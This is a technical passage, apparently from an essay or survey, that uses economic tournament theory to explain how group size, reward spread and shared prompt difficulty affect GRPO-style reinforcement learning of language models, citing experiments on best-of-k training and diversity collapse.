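Training for the best of several attempts can also improve single attempts when the variation comes from the responses themselves. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a protein-design model on a task where the reward depended only on how strongly the protein repels water. The reward had a modest peak at a low value, a penalty in the middle and a higher peak beyond it. Ordinary training settled on the modest peak and averaged 3.18 per attempt, while training for the best of eight reached the higher peak and averaged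 9.82 per attempt. The result is similar to that of the risk-seeking policy in the experiment with 100 actions.

The second task required a protein whose properties balanced those of a given input, so the right answer changed with each prompt. The best-of-eight model averaged 5.67 in a single attempt, compared with 7.26 for ordinary training, but its best of 32 attempts averaged 9.94, compared with 8.89. It produced a wider range of proteins but was less accurate at choosing the right one, and in a single attempt that uncertainty had the same effect as luck.

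A developer can also use different schedules for different qualities of a response. Parmas and colleagues rewarded correctness in the top two of four responses and penalized length only in the two longest. On the larger Qwen model, single-attempt success was 40.3%, almost the same as without the length penalty. When they instead penalized length in every response under GRPO, the answers became very short and success fell to 15.7%.

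## Spread, ties and the number of samples

A prize schedule can make a policy's responses more or less varied, and that variety also affects how much the policy can learn by comparing them. The formula for two workers can be misleading here. More luck weakens a worker's effort, but a policy whose responses were all equally good would learn nothing from comparing them.

### Spread as luck and as signal

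In the original numerical example, halving the standard deviation of luck from 1 to 0.5 doubles each worker's effort from 0.28 to 0.56.

Now suppose a policy's responses to one prompt vary in quality in the same way, and a perfect judge compares them with responses from a frozen copy of the policy. If the standard deviation is 1, small gains in average quality raise the policy's win rate by 0.28 per unit. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the increase is 0.56 per unit. These rates are the same as the workers'. The rate is higher when the standard deviation is smaller because the responses are closer in quality, so a small improvement changes more results.

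A policy improves by making some of its responses more likely and others less so. When the responses are similar in quality, the same shift in probabilities raises the average quality by less. Some training methods allow for this by dividing the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the policy's probabilities change when a parameter changes. The size of a step then reflects how much the policy's behaviour changes rather than how far the parameter moves. For the mean of a normal distribution, the Fisher information is one divided by the variance.

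| Standard deviation | Effort of each worker | Slope of the policy's win rate | Fisher information | Scaled training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.14 |

The replicator equation gives the same two steps if a response's fitness is its win rate. Halving the spread doesn't change any win rate, because each response still beats the same share of the others, but it halves the differences in quality between responses, so the step in average quality is half as large. If training used the judge's raw scores instead of wins, halving the spread would cut the step to a quarter.

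Ordinary gradient steps depend on how the policy is parameterised. If the policy's only parameter is average quality, the steps are 0.28 and 0.56, the same as the workers' efforts. If the parameter is average quality measured in standard deviations, average quality moves by 0.28 and 0.14. A language model has billions of parameters and none of them is average quality, so neither calculation predicts its steps exactly. The second is probably the better guide, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one kind of response rarely samples anything else to learn from.

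All this concerns sampling variation, since outside luck such as judge error only weakens the signal.

Variance is only a rough guide to how luck affects workers' effort, too. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two distributions of luck between −1 and 1. Values near zero are the most likely in the first, and values near −1 and 1 are the most likely in the second. The second has three times the variance, yet two or three contestants competing for a single prize work equally hard under both. Four or more contestants work less hard under the first, despite its lower variance. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that a change in luck reduces effort for every prize schedule and number of contestants only if it never narrows the gap between any two percentiles. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution meets this condition.

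If the same two distributions described the quality of a policy's responses, average quality under the replicator equation would rise at a rate of 0.12 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Training would therefore go faster with the wider spread, although two workers in a contest would exert the same effort under either distribution.

### When every sample gets the same mark

With right-or-wrong marks, the size of a GRPO update is tied exactly to the spread of the marks. Suppose k of G samples are correct, and compare the average direction that makes the correct samples more likely with the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that the update is the difference between these two directions multiplied by

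√(k(G − k)) / G

The multiplier is the variance of the marks before GRPO divides by their standard deviation, and the standard deviation afterwards. In a group of eight, the multiplier after division is 0.5 if four samples are correct, 0.33 if one is, and zero if all or none are.

When every sample in a group gets the same mark, the group's rewards therefore do not change the policy. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G samples contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

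| Success rate | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

When all eight samples in a group get the same mark, the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens in most groups once the success rate falls below about 8% or rises above about 92%. Among rival workers, by contrast, a near tie strengthens each worker's incentive.

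A judge that has to rank the samples can always produce an order, but the order may not reflect any real difference in quality. If all eight answers are equally wrong and the judge orders them at random, the updates cancel on average, but each one still adds noise to training.

How often every sample in a group gets the same reward depends on how well the problems' difficulty suits the policy. The same paper used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had attempted 64 times each. At those success rates, the samples would all tie in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a GRPO run on the MATH problem set with groups of eight. About 59% of its 16,882 steps produced groups with no variation in reward, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. In a run described in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward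 GRPO* (2026), the samples all tied in 69% of 800 groups, and in most of those groups every sample was wrong.

The policy can change even when every sample in a group gets the same reward. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a KL penalty still acts when every advantage is zero. An all-correct group on a problem the policy has just mastered can therefore pull it slightly back towards the reference policy.

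### Avoiding silent groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws extra groups and discards those whose samples all receive the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares the three methods in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, had reached 88%. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Unlike in a language model, learning to solve one problem could not help or harm another, because each simulated prompt had its own parameter.

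A developer can also give some problems more samples than others. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) calculates that the update is largest when half the samples succeed, which is a reason to favor problems of middling difficulty. Another option is to compare each sample with a constant instead of the group's average, as in Lazear and Rosen's fixed standard. If all eight answers are wrong, they all fall short of the standard, and training discourages each of them.

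Finer scores can separate attempts that share an outcome. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, adds a measure of how well each attempt went. With 512 attempts per update, this measure helped most in groups of eight and made almost no difference in groups of 32, where it is rarer for every attempt to have the same outcome.

But finer marks are useful only if they are informative. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested rewards for partial progress on very hard problems, where the policy was right about 2% of the time and 89% of groups were unanimous. Over three runs, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points with these rewards and rose by 2.6 points without them. Three runs are too few to show that the rewards did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. The paper suggests that progress was hard to estimate, since a specialised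 mathematics model solved only 13% of the tested problems in four attempts.

### How training uses up its own spread

In Lazear and Rosen's contest, luck has the same distribution however hard the workers try, whereas training a policy changes the distribution its samples are drawn from. Training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, as intended, but it can also concentrate probability on a few of the right ones, since the more common of two equally good methods tends to become even more common.

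*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of a Qwen model's correct answers before and after GRPO. All three measures of diversity fell on all six sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, one measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace much of the loss to training for too long. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the MATH problems for 20 passes (epochs), with eight samples per problem. During training, the share of problems with at least seven correct samples rose from 16% to 64%. The table gives average results on two harder benchmarks.

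| | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Success within 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs barely improved the success rate with a single attempt and lowered it by 4.6 points with many. Chen and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If one sample in eight is correct and the true success rate is also one in eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can barely raise the chance of success within 256 attempts, but it can still narrow the policy.

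The argument is a little too strong, because one success in eight can also come from a problem with a much lower true success rate. If the true rate is 1%, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct sample. At that rate, all 256 attempts would fail about 8% of the time, so some room for improvement remains.

When Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems with no correct sample, success within 256 attempts rose above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks. Updating on problems with more correct samples produced progressively larger declines. This experiment would not work with plain GRPO, because its rewards have no effect when every sample fails. Chen and colleagues' basic formulation gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which can make that answer less likely regardless of how the rest of the group performs. Their results also present a difficulty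 for developers, because the problems that produce the largest updates contribute almost nothing to success within many attempts.

Researchers disagree about what the decline means. *What Broke & Why* reports that training a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters raised its success rate in one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones. These figures are weak support for that conclusion, because the drop could be from 20 solved problems to 19 in a set of 30. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that some that were unsolvable at first, even in 256 attempts, became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable, so the total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems.

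*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) adds that counts of different answers don't show whether a policy failed because it never began a valid approach or because it began one and then went wrong.

Lost variety also leads to silent groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links the problem to too much supervised training, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to copy example answers. At the worst point in its experiments, 85% of groups were silent and the policy had almost stopped learning.

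*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the existing remedies into penalties for distributions that are too concentrated, training for success in several attempts, and changes to the data or the training schedule. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses the imbalance directly by spreading reinforcement more evenly among the correct answers. However, different measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In the comparison from *Preserving Reasoning Diversity*, the R1-Zero-Div method pushed one measure close to its maximum on most problem sets, while another fell below the starting model's level on five of the six sets.

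### More rivals for a worker

In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) consider k equally able people who compete for one prize. Adding rivals lowers each person's chance of winning, but they show that the effect on effort depends on the shape of the distribution of luck.

A little more effort changes the result only for a contestant who is almost level with their best rival. In equilibrium everyone works equally hard, so the best rival is the luckiest one. As k grows, that rival's luck moves towards the top of the distribution. Each contestant's effort rises if the density of luck is higher there and falls if it is lower.

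Total effort depends on the failure rate, which is the density of luck at some level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. When effort e lowers a contestant's utility by e²/2, adding contestants raises total effort if the failure rate rises with luck and lowers it if the failure rate falls. The failure rate falls when luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good luck is not especially rare.

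For example, suppose a contestant's luck exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), for any x above zero. The density is 1/(1 + x)² and the failure rate is 1/(1 + x), and both fall as x grows. Ryvkin and Drugov's formula then gives an effort of 2/(k(k + 1)) for each of the k contestants and a total of 2/(k + 1).

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
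| 8 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

With eight contestants, the luckiest of a person's seven rivals has luck above 9.6 half the time. No effort worth making could make up for that much luck, so people mostly stop trying. A firm that wants more total effort should therefore invite fewer contestants.

Adding rivals has different effects under other distributions of luck. If luck is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, each person's effort stays the same as rivals join, so total effort grows in proportion to the number of contestants. If luck is exponentially distributed, the total stays constant. If luck is normally distributed, as in the original example, each person's effort is 0.28 in a contest of two or three and falls to 0.18 in a contest of eight, but the total rises from 0.56 with two contestants to 1.42 with eight.

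There is little evidence on how real people respond to changes in the distribution of luck. Ryvkin and Drugov knew of only one experiment that varied its shape, by List and colleagues. Individual effort broadly followed the theory, and total effort rose with the number of contestants in all three conditions. None of the conditions had a heavy tail, so the experiment did not test the surprising case.

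### More samples for a policy

Unlike a rival contestant, a sample can't become discouraged when the group grows. A developer who draws 64 samples instead of eight gets a more accurate update and fewer groups whose samples all tie and so contribute nothing to it, but uses eight times as much computation per prompt.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains where the accuracy comes from. Without the division by the standard deviation, a GRPO update is an average over every pair of samples in the group. Each pair contributes the difference between the two scores multiplied by the difference between the directions that make the two samples more likely. A group of eight therefore works like a round-robin of 28 matches in which the margin of victory counts, and a group of 64 works like one with 2,016.

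If the number of samples per update is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues divide the error in the update into three parts, which are proportional to 1/B, 1/(BG) and 1/(BG²) for B prompts with G samples each. The 1/B part comes from the choice of prompts, so it grows as larger groups reduce the number of prompts. The 1/(BG) part depends only on the total number of samples. The 1/(BG²) part comes from estimating a prompt's average score from a few samples, and it shrinks as groups grow. The best group size balances the first and third parts, and in theory it doesn't depend on the total number of samples.

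Their experiments suggest that the exact group size matters little. On GSM8K, groups of 32 did best at most points in training, but the differences between sizes were mostly not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, the best size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest, which the theory does not predict. Accuracy on MATH stayed between 74.9% and 78.2% for all sizes from 4 to 128, with one run for each setting.

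Other studies also find diminishing returns. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the direction of updates with a much more accurate estimate. At the largest batch size it checked, groups of 16 came close to the best result in every setting. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that an update moves the parameters along about two main directions whether the group has two samples or eight. Extra samples make those directions more accurate without adding new ones.

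Hard prompts need more samples. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates how many samples bring the average update within 5% of the size it would have with a large group. A prompt that the policy solves half the time needs 11, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. Using the same group size for every prompt therefore draws too many samples for the first kind and too few for the second.

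When rewards depend on rank, a developer has to distinguish the number of samples from the number of contestants. Parmas and colleagues can draw 64 samples and still train for the best of four, by averaging over all the ways to choose four of them. Drawing more samples makes the estimate steadier, while raising the number of contestants from four to eight changes what the policy is training for and makes the estimate noisier unless the developer also draws more samples. The number of contestants is the closer equivalent of Ryvkin and Drugov's k, but it acts through the prize schedule and not through discouragement.

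### Luck that everyone shares

Lazear and Rosen noted that a disturbance that affects everyone equally doesn't change their ranking. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) ask when this makes a tournament worthwhile. In their model, a worker's output is the sum of a personal part, which depends on effort and luck, and a shock that is the same for everyone. The workers dislike risk, and the firm can either run a tournament or pay each worker according to their own output.

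Without a shared shock, paying workers for their own output is better than a tournament. To prove this, Green and Stokey take any tournament and work out how well off a worker would be on average at each level of output, given the likely ranks. The firm can promise the worker that average instead. The worker then has the same reason to make an effort but no longer faces the risk of a rival's good luck. If workers dislike risk, the firm can therefore pay them less on average.

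If the shared shock is large enough, a tournament works better than individual pay. Individual pay makes workers' income depend on good and bad years that have nothing to do with their effort, while a ranking removes the shock completely and adds only the personal luck of rivals. In a very large group, rivals' luck stops mattering because a worker's rank accurately measures the personal part of output, and the firm does as well as if it could observe the shock.

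Samples for one prompt similarly share that prompt's difficulty. Suppose differences in difficulty give the prompts' average scores a standard deviation of 3, and samples for the same prompt vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. If the software compares each score with the average over all prompts, the differences have a variance of 10, mostly because some prompts are easier than others. If it compares each sample with the average of seven others for the same prompt, the variance is about 1.14. The extra 0.14 comes from the luck of the other seven samples, which corresponds to the rivals' luck in Green and Stokey's model. If all prompts were equally difficult, comparing within groups would be slightly worse, with a variance of 1.14 instead of 1.

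The result for large groups also holds for GRPO. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as a group grows, GRPO becomes as accurate as a method that uses each prompt's true average score. In their tests on arithmetic problems, it was already close with eight samples.

This only works if the samples share a prompt. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) applied GRPO to classic control tasks and formed groups from episodes that might have little in common. Groups of eight generally did better than larger groups of up to 128. This suggests that larger groups may not help when their members are unrelated, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of shared difficulty.

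Subtracting the group's average removes an error only if it shifts every score equally. If the answer key is wrong, correct responses score 0 and those that repeat the key's mistake score 1, so the comparison reinforces the mistake.

In Green and Stokey's account, removing a shared shock is useful because it insures workers against risk. If workers did not mind risk, they would accept good and bad years without asking for higher average pay, and the firm would gain nothing by protecting them. Such insurance has no value for a policy trained on average reward, because that objective is risk-neutral and samples receive no pay. Removing shared difficulty still helps training because it makes the update less noisy, so the policy learns more from the same number of samples.
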